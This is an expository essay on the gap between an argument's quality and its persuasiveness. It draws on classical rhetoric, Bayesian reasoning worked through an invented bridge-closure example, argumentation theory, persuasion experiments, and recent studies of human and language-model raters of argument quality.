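# Persuasive arguments, biased audiences and argument filters

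## Arguments, audiences and rhetoric

An argument consists of premises offered in support of a conclusion. In "the river has risen a metre since noon, so the lower road will flood", the first clause is the premise and the second is the conclusion. An argument is good when its premises support its conclusion, and persuasive when it convinces the people who hear it. Many arguments have only one of these qualities. Philosophers have worried about this gap between quality and persuasiveness since the fourth century BC, psychologists have tried to measure it, and lawyers have written rules to limit it. The main questions are how wide the gap is, how much biased listeners and hostile speakers widen it, and whether any rule or procedure can narrow it.

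In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Marcin Lewiński distinguish arguments by how strongly the premises support the conclusion. In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, if all humans are living beings and all living beings are mortal, then all humans are mortal. Courts and councils mostly hear weaker arguments. A prosecutor who argues that the defendant's guilt best explains the evidence makes guilt more probable, but the defendant may still be innocent. Dutilh Novaes and Lewiński also distinguish an argument, a product they call valid or invalid, from argumentation, the activity of exchanging reasons, which they call persuasive or heated.

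Argument quality is how well the premises support the conclusion, regardless of the audience, though philosophers disagree about the right standard. Persuasiveness is how far the argument moves a particular audience towards its conclusion, so it always depends on who the audience is. Aristotle wrote in *Rhetoric* that a persuasive statement "is persuasive because there is somebody whom it persuades". He added that the theory of rhetoric deals with types of listener rather than individuals, much as medicine studies classes of patients, not Socrates in particular.

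The audience is everyone who hears the argument. The decision-maker is the person or group whose verdict the speakers want to influence, such as a judge, a jury, a committee or the voters. Aristotle drew nearly the same distinction: a hearer is either a judge with something to decide or an observer who only assesses the speaker's skill. His judges include members of the assembly, who decide whether a future course of action will do good or harm, and jurors, who decide whether someone acted unjustly in the past. He noted that political orators often ignore whether it is unjust to enslave innocent neighbours, because they argue about whether it is advantageous. A premise is relevant when its truth would make the conclusion more or less probable. Since different bodies decide different questions, a premise can be relevant to one body's decision but not to another's.

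### The orator and the doctor

The classic statement of the problem is in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates asks Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, what his art can do. Gorgias replies that it can persuade judges, councillors, the assembly and any other public meeting. As evidence, he says he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them by rhetoric alone when the doctor could not. He then makes the larger claim that if an orator and a doctor competed before any city's assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it.

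Socrates questions this claim in stages. He first has Gorgias agree that learning and believing differ, since a belief can be false and knowledge cannot. It follows that some persuasion produces knowledge and some produces only belief. Gorgias accepts that orators in the courts produce only belief, because nobody could teach so many people such important matters in so short a time. Socrates then turns to the word "crowd", and Gorgias concedes that the orator would not be more convincing than the doctor before people who know medicine. The orator therefore has the advantage only before people who don't, and Socrates concludes, in Benjamin Jowett's translation, that "the ignorant is more persuasive with the ignorant than he who has knowledge". The orator doesn't need to know anything about health, only how to seem to know. Gorgias is not embarrassed by this conclusion and considers it a great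 convenience.

Plato wrote both parts, so the exchange is not evidence of how Greek cities chose their physicians. It is useful for the point Socrates gets Gorgias to concede, that the orator wins because his listeners cannot check what he tells them and would lose before listeners who could. How often real audiences are in that position is a separate question, on which Gorgias has a fair reply. When Socrates objects that a city consults master-builders about its walls and harbours, Gorgias answers that Athens owed its own to the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, who were statesmen.

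The bedside story also deserves more attention than Socrates gives it. The doctor had the knowledge but failed to persuade the patient, and the orator talked the patient into a treatment that he presumably needed. Persuasive skill can persuade people of sound conclusions as well as bad ones. Gorgias compares it to boxing, and says that if a trained boxer beats his father, we should blame the boxer, not the trainer.

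### Aristotle's three means of persuasion

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, was less suspicious of rhetoric than his teacher. He held that a speech can persuade through its reasoning, the speaker's character or the audience's emotions. Later writers often call these by their Greek names, *logos*, *ethos* and *pathos*.

Reasoning before a crowd takes two main forms. One is the enthymeme, a short deduction that leaves out whatever the audience can supply. To show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown for its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at Olympia, because everybody knows that the prize there is a crown. The other is the example, which argues from one case to a similar one. A speaker might argue that Dionysius is planning to make himself a despot because he is asking for a bodyguard, as Peisistratus and Theagenes did before they became despots. Aristotle counted apparent proofs here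 alongside real ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* (2002), a fallacy has much the same persuasive effect as a proof if the audience fails to notice it. A speech that relies only on reasoning can therefore persuade people even if the reasoning is bad.

Speakers persuade through character when they seem credible. Aristotle wanted the speech itself to create this impression, rather than the speaker's earlier reputation. To seem credible, a speaker has to display practical intelligence, virtue and goodwill. An audience may suspect that an intelligent speaker who lacks virtue has bad aims. Even if the speaker is both intelligent and virtuous, the audience may suspect that a lack of goodwill will keep the speaker from sharing the best advice. Aristotle thought character was almost the most effective means of persuasion, especially where certainty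 is impossible and opinions are divided.

Emotion changes how people see the same facts. A juror in a friendly mood thinks the accused did little or no wrong, while an angry juror thinks the opposite. Aristotle's technique for arousing an emotion starts from its definition. He defines anger as a painful desire for revenge for an undeserved slight, so a speaker who wants to anger an audience must convince it that a particular person has unjustly slighted it.

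Appeals to character and emotion can be legitimate. People who cannot follow a technical report have good reason to ask whether its author is competent and disinterested, because the answer is second-hand evidence about whether the report is right. It is also reasonable to fear a real danger. Character and emotion mislead when they are irrelevant to the decision, and bad reasoning misleads too.

Aristotle was mostly optimistic about audiences. He held that true and just things naturally tend to prevail because they are easier to prove and to believe, so when judges go wrong, the fault lies with speakers who argued the better case badly. But he soon added that even the most exact knowledge will not persuade some audiences, because some people cannot be instructed. Dutilh Novaes and Lewiński write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that whether good arguments do persuade is largely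 an empirical question.

### The Areopagus rule

The Areopagus, an old Athenian court that tried homicides, did not rely on its audience's good sense. It forbade litigants to talk about anything off the point, which Athenian law called "speaking outside the subject." Aristotle approved of the ban. He wrote that moving a judge to anger, envy or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and that a litigant's only business is to show that the alleged thing did or did not happen.

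The Areopagus tried to stop litigants from making irrelevant appeals, rather than relying on its judges to resist them. Its rule is an early example of an argument filter, which is any rule, structure or procedure that excludes, discounts or orders arguments by their quality before the verdict. Modern rules of evidence work similarly.

Aristotle also explained why he thought courts needed such a rule and assemblies did not. He argued that jurors, who decide other people's affairs, listen for their own satisfaction and with partiality, and "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them". Members of an assembly decide about their own vital interests and can look after themselves. Aristotle offers no evidence for this, and it fits poorly with his complaint earlier in the same chapter that members of the assembly, as well as jurors, let friendship, hatred and self-interest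 cloud their view of the truth. Having a stake in the outcome may make listeners more careful, but it may also make them more partial. In the *Politics*, Aristotle also described demagogues who used rhetoric to overthrow democracies, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that assembly members can look after themselves.

That earlier complaint was part of an argument for a different remedy, which was to leave the judge less to decide. Good lawmakers are rare, so a city does better to rely on a few of them than on every juror. Lawmakers also have time to think, and they make laws for future cases in general, while jurors must decide quickly about a particular person they may like or loathe. The law should therefore define as much as it can and leave the judge with questions of fact.

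Aristotle condemns appeals to emotion in the first chapter of *Rhetoric* but lists them among the proper means of persuasion in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews attempts to reconcile the two chapters. Some scholars early in the twentieth century blamed a second author or an inept editor. Others suggest that the first chapter describes a well-ordered city and the second a less ideal one. Christof Rapp proposes that Aristotle was attacking ready-made emotional set pieces that speakers could use in any case and that therefore had nothing to do with the one at hand. If Rapp is right, an emotional appeal should be judged mainly by its relevance to the case. A victim's account of the insult that started a fight may anger the jurors and still belong in the trial. A plea for pity on the defendant's children does not help the jurors decide whether he struck the blow. A filter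 that removed everything emotional would remove the victim's account as well as the plea.

### The bridge: an invented example

Suppose that a town council must decide whether to close an old road bridge. (The town and all the numbers are invented.) The councillors are the decision-maker, and the residents in the hall are the rest of the audience. An engineer's inspection report concludes that the bridge is unsafe. A resident then attacks the engineer as an outsider who has no business telling the town what to do, and the hall applauds. Another speaker claims that someone forged the readings in the report.

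The councillors can use probability theory to work out how far each of these should move them, once they have two numbers. The first is the prior, the probability they give to "the bridge is unsafe" before hearing anything. Suppose it is 0.30. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an inspection of this kind produces such a report for 60 per cent of unsafe bridges and 10 per cent of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is then 60 divided by 10, or 6.

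Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The council starts with odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 6 gives about 2.57, and converting the odds back to a probability gives 2.57 / 3.57 = 0.72. Counting bridges gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such bridges, 180 of the 300 unsafe ones get a bad report, and so do 70 of the 700 safe ones. So 180 of the 250 bad reports are correct, and 180 / 250 is 0.72.

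The attack on the engineer, by contrast, has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because her origin is the same whether the bridge is sound or cracked, and a resident who wants the bridge open would complain about it either way. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the council should stay at 0.30 if it heard only the attack, however loudly the hall applauded, and at 0.72 if it heard the attack after the report. The attack is irrelevant in the sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), where evidence is irrelevant to a hypothesis if the hypothesis is exactly as probable with it as without it.

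The same arithmetic can measure the gap between an argument's quality and its persuasiveness. If the applause lowers the councillors' probability that the bridge is unsafe from 0.72 to 0.50, their odds fall from 2.57 to 1. They have treated the attack as if it were more than two and a half times as likely to occur when the bridge is safe as when it is unsafe, although it is not.

Some remarks about the engineer would be relevant. If the resident had shown that the engineer's firm stood to win the contract for a new bridge, the council would have had reason to think a bad report more likely even for a safe bridge, and so to give the report a ratio below 6. Dutilh Novaes and Lewiński write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, in general, criticizing an expert's abilities or interests is legitimate when the argument rests on the expert's authority, and that the fallacious personal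 attack is an abuse of such criticism.

Councillors should not all end up at 0.72, because they may start from different probabilities. One who began at 0.10 should move to 0.40 on hearing the report, and one who began at 0.60 should move to 0.90. Both have followed the rule and still disagree, so disagreement after the evidence does not by itself prove that anyone is biased. They can at least agree on the ratio, which depends on how inspections turn out and not on where either of them started. Real councillors would find it harder to agree, because they would have to estimate the ratio instead of being given the figure of 6, and a biased member can skew the estimate.

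The claim of forgery is relevant, unlike the attack on the engineer's origin. If someone invented the readings and would have invented the same ones for a sound bridge, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the council should return to its earlier probability of 0.30. The council's estimate therefore depends heavily on how probable the forgery is, and so far the speaker has asserted it without giving evidence.

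## What makes an argument good

If someone did forge the inspection readings, the engineer's argument is weaker, but how the forgery weakens it depends on how she words it. Suppose she argues that the bridge has deep cracks, so it is unsafe. The forgery takes away her reason for believing the premise, although the premise would strongly support the conclusion if it were true. Suppose she argues instead that the report describes deep cracks, so the bridge is unsafe. That premise is still true, but it no longer gives much support to the conclusion.

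Argument quality concerns only the support that the premises, taken as true, give the conclusion. Whether the premises are true is a separate question, which only some standards of quality consider. The standards also disagree about what support is and whether it comes in degrees.

### Logical validity

The engineer's argument is invalid. An inspection of this kind condemns one safe bridge in ten, so the bridge could be safe despite the bad report. She can make the argument valid by adding the premise that every bridge such an inspection condemns is unsafe, but that premise is false, since 70 of the 250 bad reports in the invented count concerned safe bridges.

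The resident who attacked her can use the same device by arguing, "No outsider can judge our bridge, the engineer is an outsider, so she cannot judge our bridge." This argument is valid, although its first premise is absurd.

Validity also cannot rank invalid arguments. In *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, the psychologist Ulrike Hahn (2020) gives the example of a drug that people consider safe because clinical trials found no side effects. The argument is invalid whether there was one sloppy trial or fifty thorough ones, because the conclusion could still be false. But fifty thorough trials are a much better reason to take the drug. Most everyday arguments are like this. For example, a running engine is a good reason to think that someone is in the car, though the car may be empty.

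### Informal tests and rules of discussion

Informal logicians, who study arguments in ordinary language, proposed a looser test. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair call an argument cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to support it. The resident's attack fails on relevance. The engineer's report is relevant, and it is acceptable unless the speaker who alleged forgery has some evidence. Sufficiency is harder to judge. A probability of 0.72 may be sufficient for closing the bridge until a second inspection but not for demolishing it, and the test sets no threshold.

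"Acceptable" is also a less demanding standard than "true". Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* that informal logicians chose it because the truth is often unclear, and that a premise is acceptable if the target audience could rationally believe it. The measure therefore depends partly on the audience again. The word "rationally" limits the audience's influence, because mere dislike of the engineer does not make her readings unacceptable. But two audiences with different background knowledge could reasonably rate the same argument differently.

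Douglas Walton sorted everyday arguments into types called schemes and attached critical questions to each. Hahn puts the catalogue at more than 60 schemes. The case for closing the bridge is an appeal to expert opinion, and the questions for that scheme include whether the engineer is an expert in the right field, whether she is trustworthy and whether other experts agree with her. Peter Jan Schellens and G. Verhoeven devised a similar method. One of their schemes covers explanations, such as the argument that there are probably cracks because the readings are bad and cracks would explain them. The questions for this scheme include whether there is reason to doubt the readings and whether anything else, such as a faulty gauge, could plausibly explain them. A councillor can put these questions to the speaker who alleged forgery to find out whether he can support his claim.

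The questions identify what to check but not how much weight to give each answer. If one other engineer disagrees with the report, the council still has to decide how much to discount the report. Hahn makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, which divides an argument into parts such as the claim, the data offered for it, a warrant that connects them and backing for the warrant. A worthless argument can have all of these parts. "An outsider wrote this report, outsiders don't understand our river, and our grandparents always said so" supplies data, a warrant and backing for the claim that the council should ignore the report.

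In another approach, pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst treat argumentation as a discussion that aims to resolve a difference of opinion, and they set rules for conducting it fairly. The freedom rule allows participants to put forward arguments, so a resident breaks it by saying that an outsider has no business telling the town what to do. His remark is only a poor argument by the other standards, but in pragma-dialectics it is also an attempt to stop somebody else from arguing. Another rule concerns the burden of proof, which a speaker tries to shift onto the engineer by alleging forgery and then challenging her to prove her innocence.

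Hahn objects that the burden of proof cannot explain why an argument is weak. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" seems weak even to someone who reads it outside any discussion. The argument that a drug is safe because trials found no side effects has the same structure but may be strong. We can call the ghost argument an illegitimate shift of the burden only if we already know that it is poor. The objection succeeds against using the rules to measure an argument's strength, but not against using them to run a council meeting, where the engineer needs to be able to speak before anyone can weigh what she says.

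### The Bayesian measure

Hahn's own standard, developed with the psychologist Mike Oaksford, is how far an argument should change a rational person's belief. If two arguments support the same claim and the listener starts from the same prior, the better argument is the one that should move the listener further. Comparing arguments for different claims requires a measure that leaves out the prior, such as the likelihood ratio. By this measure, the engineer's report, with a ratio of 6, is a much better argument than the attack on her, with a ratio of 1.

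This approach changes how we think about fallacies, the types of argument that textbooks warn against. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), Hahn and Oaksford present them as strong or weak depending on their content. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006), they had examined arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes, and matched each with widely accepted arguments of the same structure.

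An argument from ignorance about the bridge would be "nobody has found anything wrong with it, so it is safe". A speaker could use the same words however many engineers had inspected the bridge, but the strength of the argument depends on those inspections. The council starts with a probability of 0.70 that the bridge is safe. If nobody has inspected it, nobody would have found anything wrong whether or not it was safe, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.70. If one engineer has inspected it and given it a clean report, the probability rises to 0.84, because 90 per cent of safe bridges and 40 per cent of unsafe ones get a clean report, a ratio of 0.90 / 0.40, or 2.25. Three clean reports from engineers who worked independently multiply the odds by 2.25 three times, or by about 11.4 in total, which brings the probability to 0.96.

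An appeal to authority varies in the same way. In the table below, which again uses invented figures, three people say the bridge is unsafe and the council starts from 0.30.

| Who says the bridge is unsafe | Chance of saying so if it is unsafe | Chance of saying so if it is safe | Likelihood ratio | New probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent engineer | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.72 |
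| An engineer whose firm would build the replacement | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.46 |
| A famous surgeon who has never seen the bridge | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.30 |

Authority in the sense of power or fame need not be connected with the truth, as Hahn notes, while relevant expertise usually is. The source's reliability also matters, as the table's second row shows, and Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the Bayesian measure can capture important aspects of it. The measure also does not require a causal link between evidence and claim. In Hahn's example, shoe size is evidence of reading ability because both increase with a child's age.

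Hahn gives two reasons to accept probability theory as the standard. The first is that people who break its rules can lose money whatever happens. A councillor who gives a probability of 0.6 to both "the bridge is unsafe" and "the bridge is safe" should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the bridge is unsafe, and 60 pence for one that pays £1 if it is safe. The two tickets cost her £1.20, but she will collect exactly £1. The second reason is accuracy. If one measures the error of a belief by the squared distance between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), formal results show that following the Bayesian rules minimises a person's inaccuracy across all the possibilities they can entertain.

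Neither answer gives the council a way to get its likelihood ratios. A resident who is convinced that outside engineers condemn every bridge they see will give the report a ratio of 1 without being inconsistent. Hahn accepts that probability theory, like logic, cannot establish whether the premises are true, and that people may assign different probabilities. The record of past inspections could show the resident that he is wrong, but there is no such record for an argument that a war is unjust. Hahn also reports that researchers have analysed only a handful of the fallacies in probabilistic detail. The Bayesian measure gives the clearest account of what support is, and it is most useful where somebody has counted how often the evidence appears when the claim is false.

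### A taxonomy that includes persuasion

Computer scientists who want to rate thousands of arguments from debate websites cannot work out a likelihood ratio for each, so they ask people to rate them. Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed theories of argument quality and combined them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions: overall quality, three main dimensions, and eleven parts of those three.

| Main dimension | Definition | Parts |
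|---|---|---|
| Cogency | The premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
| Effectiveness | The argumentation persuades the target audience or strengthens its agreement | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | The argumentation helps to resolve the issue in a way that the audience accepts | Acceptability to the audience, contribution to resolving the issue, rebuttal of foreseeable objections |

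Cogency comes closest to argument quality in the strict sense. Effectiveness means persuasiveness, and its parts include Aristotle's appeals to character and emotion. Reasonableness combines the two, because an argument that answers every objection can still score lower if the audience won't accept it. A rating of overall quality may therefore reward an argument partly for being persuasive.

The ratings that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected show how hard it is to separate the dimensions. Three experts scored 304 arguments from a debate website from 1 to 3 on every dimension. Overall quality correlated at .84 with cogency, .81 with effectiveness and .86 with reasonableness, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Cogency and effectiveness correlated at .81 with each other. The experts only estimated whether each argument would persuade an audience, so these correlations don't show that good arguments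 persuade. An expert who liked an argument may also have scored it higher on every dimension. Testing whether better arguments change more minds requires measuring people's beliefs before and after they hear the arguments.

*Argumentation Quality Assessment*, a companion paper by many of the same researchers, compared the experts' scores with the choices of online workers, who picked the more convincing argument from pairs of these arguments without any guidelines. Of the 15 dimensions, overall quality matched the workers' choices best, though only by a small margin. A council that screened written submissions by overall quality would therefore partly select for convincingness, the influence an argument filter is supposed to limit.

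### Strong by definition

Psychologists who study persuasion faced a more serious version of this problem. According to Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message respond to the quality of its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's authority. To test the model, Petty and Cacioppo needed strong and weak arguments. They used 18 short arguments for requiring American students to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They called a message strong if people told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if the thoughts were mostly unfavourable.

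Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, objected that this makes the main result true by definition. If a "strong" message failed to persuade careful readers, the researchers would conclude that the message had not been strong or the readers had not been careful, and they would keep the model. He compared finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers to finding that bachelors are unmarried. Hahn adds that a pretest shows only that a particular group considered the arguments strong, not that the group was right. The objection does not apply to the whole model, because nothing in the definition implies that strong messages lose their advantage among readers who care little about the issue. Researchers can still test that prediction.

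In 1988, Charles Areni and Richard Lutz asked readers to judge how likely the exam was to have the consequence described in each argument and, separately, how desirable that consequence was. The readers saw a difference between the strong and weak arguments only in desirability. One strong argument was that starting salaries would be higher, while a weak one was that students would be more anxious. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) describes other persuasion studies whose arguments differed in the same way. Some of the weak arguments in those studies were about consequences that were irrelevant to the participants, and others were about undesirable consequences, which made them arguments against the proposal. An experiment with such materials may show little more than that people prefer benefits to harms.

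O'Keefe's remedy was to judge the arguments by a standard that does not depend on the audience's reaction. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) reports an attempt at this, in which two judges applied Schellens and Verhoeven's questions to all 18 arguments. For the strong arguments, about 90 per cent of the answers were favourable and 3 per cent unfavourable. For the weak ones, 71 per cent were favourable and 25 per cent unfavourable. The strong arguments were indeed better, both in their evidence and in the desirability of what they promised. Areni and Lutz's readers had apparently missed the faults in the evidence.

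The same researchers then wrote new arguments in favour of an oral final exam at Dutch universities. The strong and weak versions listed the same benefits and differed only in the evidence. In both versions, grades had risen by 34 per cent at a university with such an exam, but in the weak version the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. For the claim that the exam improved teaching, the source was the Ministry of Education in the strong version and, in the weak version, a teacher, who was not a neutral judge of his own improvement. Sixty students each read one version and then rated the exam. The quality of the evidence had no detectable effect on their attitudes, even among students who believed they would soon have to take the exam. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts that the students wrote down mentioned the weaknesses.

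The experiment had 15 students in each of its four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. But it does show that, under an independent standard, an argument can be better and still fail to persuade anybody, which the pretest method rules out.

### How well raters agree

A filter that screens arguments by quality cannot be more accurate than its quality ratings. Researchers usually check ratings by measuring agreement, often with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. When seven of the researchers behind the taxonomy first tried it on 20 comments, alpha was at most .22 on any dimension. After they discussed the results and refined their guidelines, the two experts who agreed most reached .51 for overall quality on the larger set of arguments. One argument for banning plastic water bottles still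 received a 1, a 2 and a 3 for effectiveness.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 sets of such ratings and recalculated agreement for the same debate arguments. Alpha for overall quality was .44 among all three experts, .23 among students, .14 among online workers and .12 for the three groups pooled.

Romberg and colleagues conclude that argument quality is unavoidably subjective and that several conflicting assessments may be valid. Hahn holds the opposite view, that people need an objective standard to correct their intuitions about an argument. Low agreement between raters is compatible with both positions, because people may also disagree when some of them are wrong. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate error from legitimate differences of opinion, although they consider it telling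 that even the experts who had devised the taxonomy often disagreed. Raters may also disagree because they favour arguments whose conclusions they already accept. Researchers can seldom test this with the published data, since only five of the 103 datasets record the raters' own position on the issue and only three record their political views.

Legal training does not obviously help people judge which argument is more persuasive. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments written by language models. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same case, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. They might have agreed more often if asked which argument was better supported.

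Several studies from 2026 tested whether language models can replace human raters. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) gave 12 models 13,952 pairs of arguments that online workers had already compared. They converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an argument's chance of winning a comparison is its score divided by the sum of both scores. An argument with a score of 3 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 three times out of four.

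The best model, which had 70 billion parameters, matched the workers' choice of first argument, second argument or tie in 53 per cent of pairs. Choosing at random matched the workers in 36 per cent, and always giving their most common answer did so in about 47 per cent. The model did better at ranking, where its scores correlated at .48 with the human ranking, against .12 for always giving the most common answer. Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa, another measure of agreement, of .49. This is less impressive than it looks, because random answers scored .29 on the same measure, where one would normally expect about zero.

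These results are weak evidence of what the leading systems of 2026 can do, because all 12 models were openly available ones from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They are also weak evidence of how far the models fell short of people, because only one worker judged each pair and nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compares how often people agree with each other and with a language model, though on persuasiveness rather than quality. Two people agreed with each other on 56 per cent of pairs, and the model agreed with the majority of people on 72 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because a majority vote cancels out some individual quirks. In a fairer test, the researchers removed one person at a time and compared both that person and the model with the remaining people. In 84 per cent of these comparisons, the model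 agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person did.

Models can also agree with one another for the wrong reasons. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three human annotators assessed legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Models and humans ranked the three experimental settings in the same order. On individual cases, though, the models' scores followed a common pattern that the humans' scores did not. A court that checked one model's ratings against another's could mistake their close agreement for accuracy.

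Ratings are more dependable when the difference between two arguments is large. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the correlation between the model's choices and the share of people who preferred an argument rose from .49 over all pairs to .66 for pairs with a large gap. *Argumentation Quality Assessment* compared online workers' reasons for rejecting an argument with experts' scores. Rejections for abusiveness matched the experts' scores for acceptability to the audience perfectly, and rejections for not addressing the topic matched their scores for relevance at .95. Both figures are probably too high, because they rest on 34 and 10 pairs and leave out every pair for which nobody gave that reason. The match was only .45 when workers complained that an argument stayed on the topic but used irrelevant reasons.

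## How far persuasiveness follows argument quality

Researchers test whether better arguments change more minds by giving people a claim with either a good or a poor argument and measuring how far they accept the claim. They grade each argument by a standard that doesn't depend on how persuasive it is, which avoids the circularity that O'Keefe objected to.

### Good and poor evidence for neutral claims

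In an experiment published in 2024, researchers tested 237 Americans and 231 Britons in this way. Because people with firm opinions on a claim may judge an argument by its conclusion, the researchers wanted claims on which few people had such opinions. They had about a hundred other people rate 50 claims, and for each country they kept ten that seemed, on average, neither probable nor improbable, such as the claim that playing computer games improves people's sense of direction.

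Each participant saw some claims with statistics, some with an expert's opinion and some with no support. In the good statistical argument about computer games, a study had found the effect in 78 per cent of 314 people, compared with 35 per cent of 46 people in the poor one. The good expert was a professor of game research, while the poor one was a professor of linguistics, who fails Walton's question about whether the expert works in the right field. Both professors simply repeated the claim.

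Participants rated how probable each claim was on a five-point scale. Good arguments raised the ratings by 0.32 points on average and poor arguments by 0.15, compared with the same claims without support. Good arguments had a clear advantage among the British participants, and it was larger for statistics than for experts. The advantage was not statistically significant among the Americans (p = .08).

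The contrast between the two countries was itself significant, and the researchers found no cultural explanation for it. The Americans could tell the good experts from the poor ones. They rated the expertise of professors from the right field 3.68 out of 5, and that of professors from the wrong field 2.78, but this difference had little effect on which claims they believed.

The researchers then combined their results with those of similar experiments in France, Germany, India, the Netherlands and Turkey. Across 26 comparisons (N = 5,052), the mean correlation between argument quality and acceptance was r = 0.197, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.146 to 0.248. Some people took part in more than one comparison, but counting each sample once gave nearly the same correlation, r = 0.211 (N = 3,345).

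This correlation is easier to understand as a comparison between two readers. The conversion below is arithmetic and not a result that the researchers reported. It treats the readers of good and poor arguments as two equal groups whose ratings follow a bell curve:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.394 / 0.980 ≈ 0.40

Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. If d is 0.40, a randomly chosen reader of the better argument is more convinced than a randomly chosen reader of the worse one about 61 per cent of the time. That figure would be 50 per cent if quality made no difference. The confidence interval for d translates to about 58 to 64 per cent.

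The effect of argument quality might be larger if the poor arguments were worse. Some readers may reasonably have given the linguist's opinion a little weight because she is a professor. Nobody worked out a likelihood ratio for each argument, so the experiments show that readers moved in the right direction but not whether they moved far enough. In the 2024 experiment, poor arguments had almost half the effect of good ones, which seems too much for a linguist who offers no evidence about computer games.

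All of this applies to claims people had little reason to care about. The residents of the invented town care whether their bridge closes, which could make them think harder about the engineer's report or resist it. The next section covers resistance. Psychologists have studied the effect of thinking harder since the 1980s.

### Thinking harder about a message

Petty and Cacioppo called this kind of thinking elaboration. The reference wiki TheorizeIt quotes a definition of it as how closely a person examines the issue-relevant arguments in a message. In their Elaboration Likelihood Model, people who elaborate a lot form an attitude from the arguments (the "central route"), while people who elaborate little form it from cues (the "peripheral route").

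A resident who drives over the bridge every day has a motive to study the inspection report, but he may not understand it. A retired engineer who lives across town may be able to understand it but not bother to read it. Both may take the peripheral route and rely on the inspector's title or the applause in the hall.

The model's main prediction is that the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones grows as people elaborate more. Researchers usually test it by varying how much the topic matters to readers personally. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the prediction, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*.

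Critics object that the model is so flexible that it is hard to refute. The same factor, such as the listener's mood, can act as a cue, an argument or a source of bias, depending on how much the listener elaborates. The rival "unimodel" holds that a single process handles both easy and hard information. This dispute is about what happens in people's heads, and Carpenter's result could hold whichever theory is right.

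A more serious doubt is that the standard strong and weak messages also differed in how attractive the promised consequences were, as Areni and Lutz found in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*. In studies that used such messages, people who thought harder may have become more sensitive to benefits and harms without getting better at spotting weak evidence. Motivation helps only if people know what to look for. The Dutch students who expected to take the oral exam had a motive to think but still missed the flaws in the evidence for it.

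If elaboration does make people more sensitive to quality, speakers with poor arguments have a reason to discourage it. They might hurry the audience, change the subject or keep the discussion vague.

### Whether good conduct costs persuasion

Speakers sometimes suspect that arguing less openly would persuade more people. They may fear that stating the conclusion will insult listeners who have already worked it out, or that spelling out every step will give critics more to attack. O'Keefe tested these fears against meta-analyses of persuasion experiments in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). He took his standards of good conduct mostly from pragma-dialectics, which requires speakers to be clear, defend their claims and answer objections.

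The table gives his averages. The last column converts each correlation to a percentage using the same arithmetic as before, so 50 per cent would mean no effect.

| What the speaker does | Compared with | Studies | Average correlation with persuasion | How often a random listener to the first version is the more convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the conclusion | Leaving it out | 17 | .10 | 56% |
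| States a specific conclusion | Stating a general one | 18 | .10 | 56% |
| Names the sources of information | Leaving them out | 13 | .07 | 54% |
| Spells out the supporting argument | Leaving parts of it unstated | 18 | .14 | 58% |
| Mentions objections and refutes them | Ignoring them | 42 | .08 | 55% |
| Mentions objections without refuting them | Ignoring them | 65 | −.05 | 47% |

Good conduct helped a little in the first five rows. Stating the conclusion explicitly helped equally with opponents and supporters, and with less and more educated listeners. *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness in Advertising* (2010) adds that Cruz found the same about explicitness in 1998, using a different set of studies.

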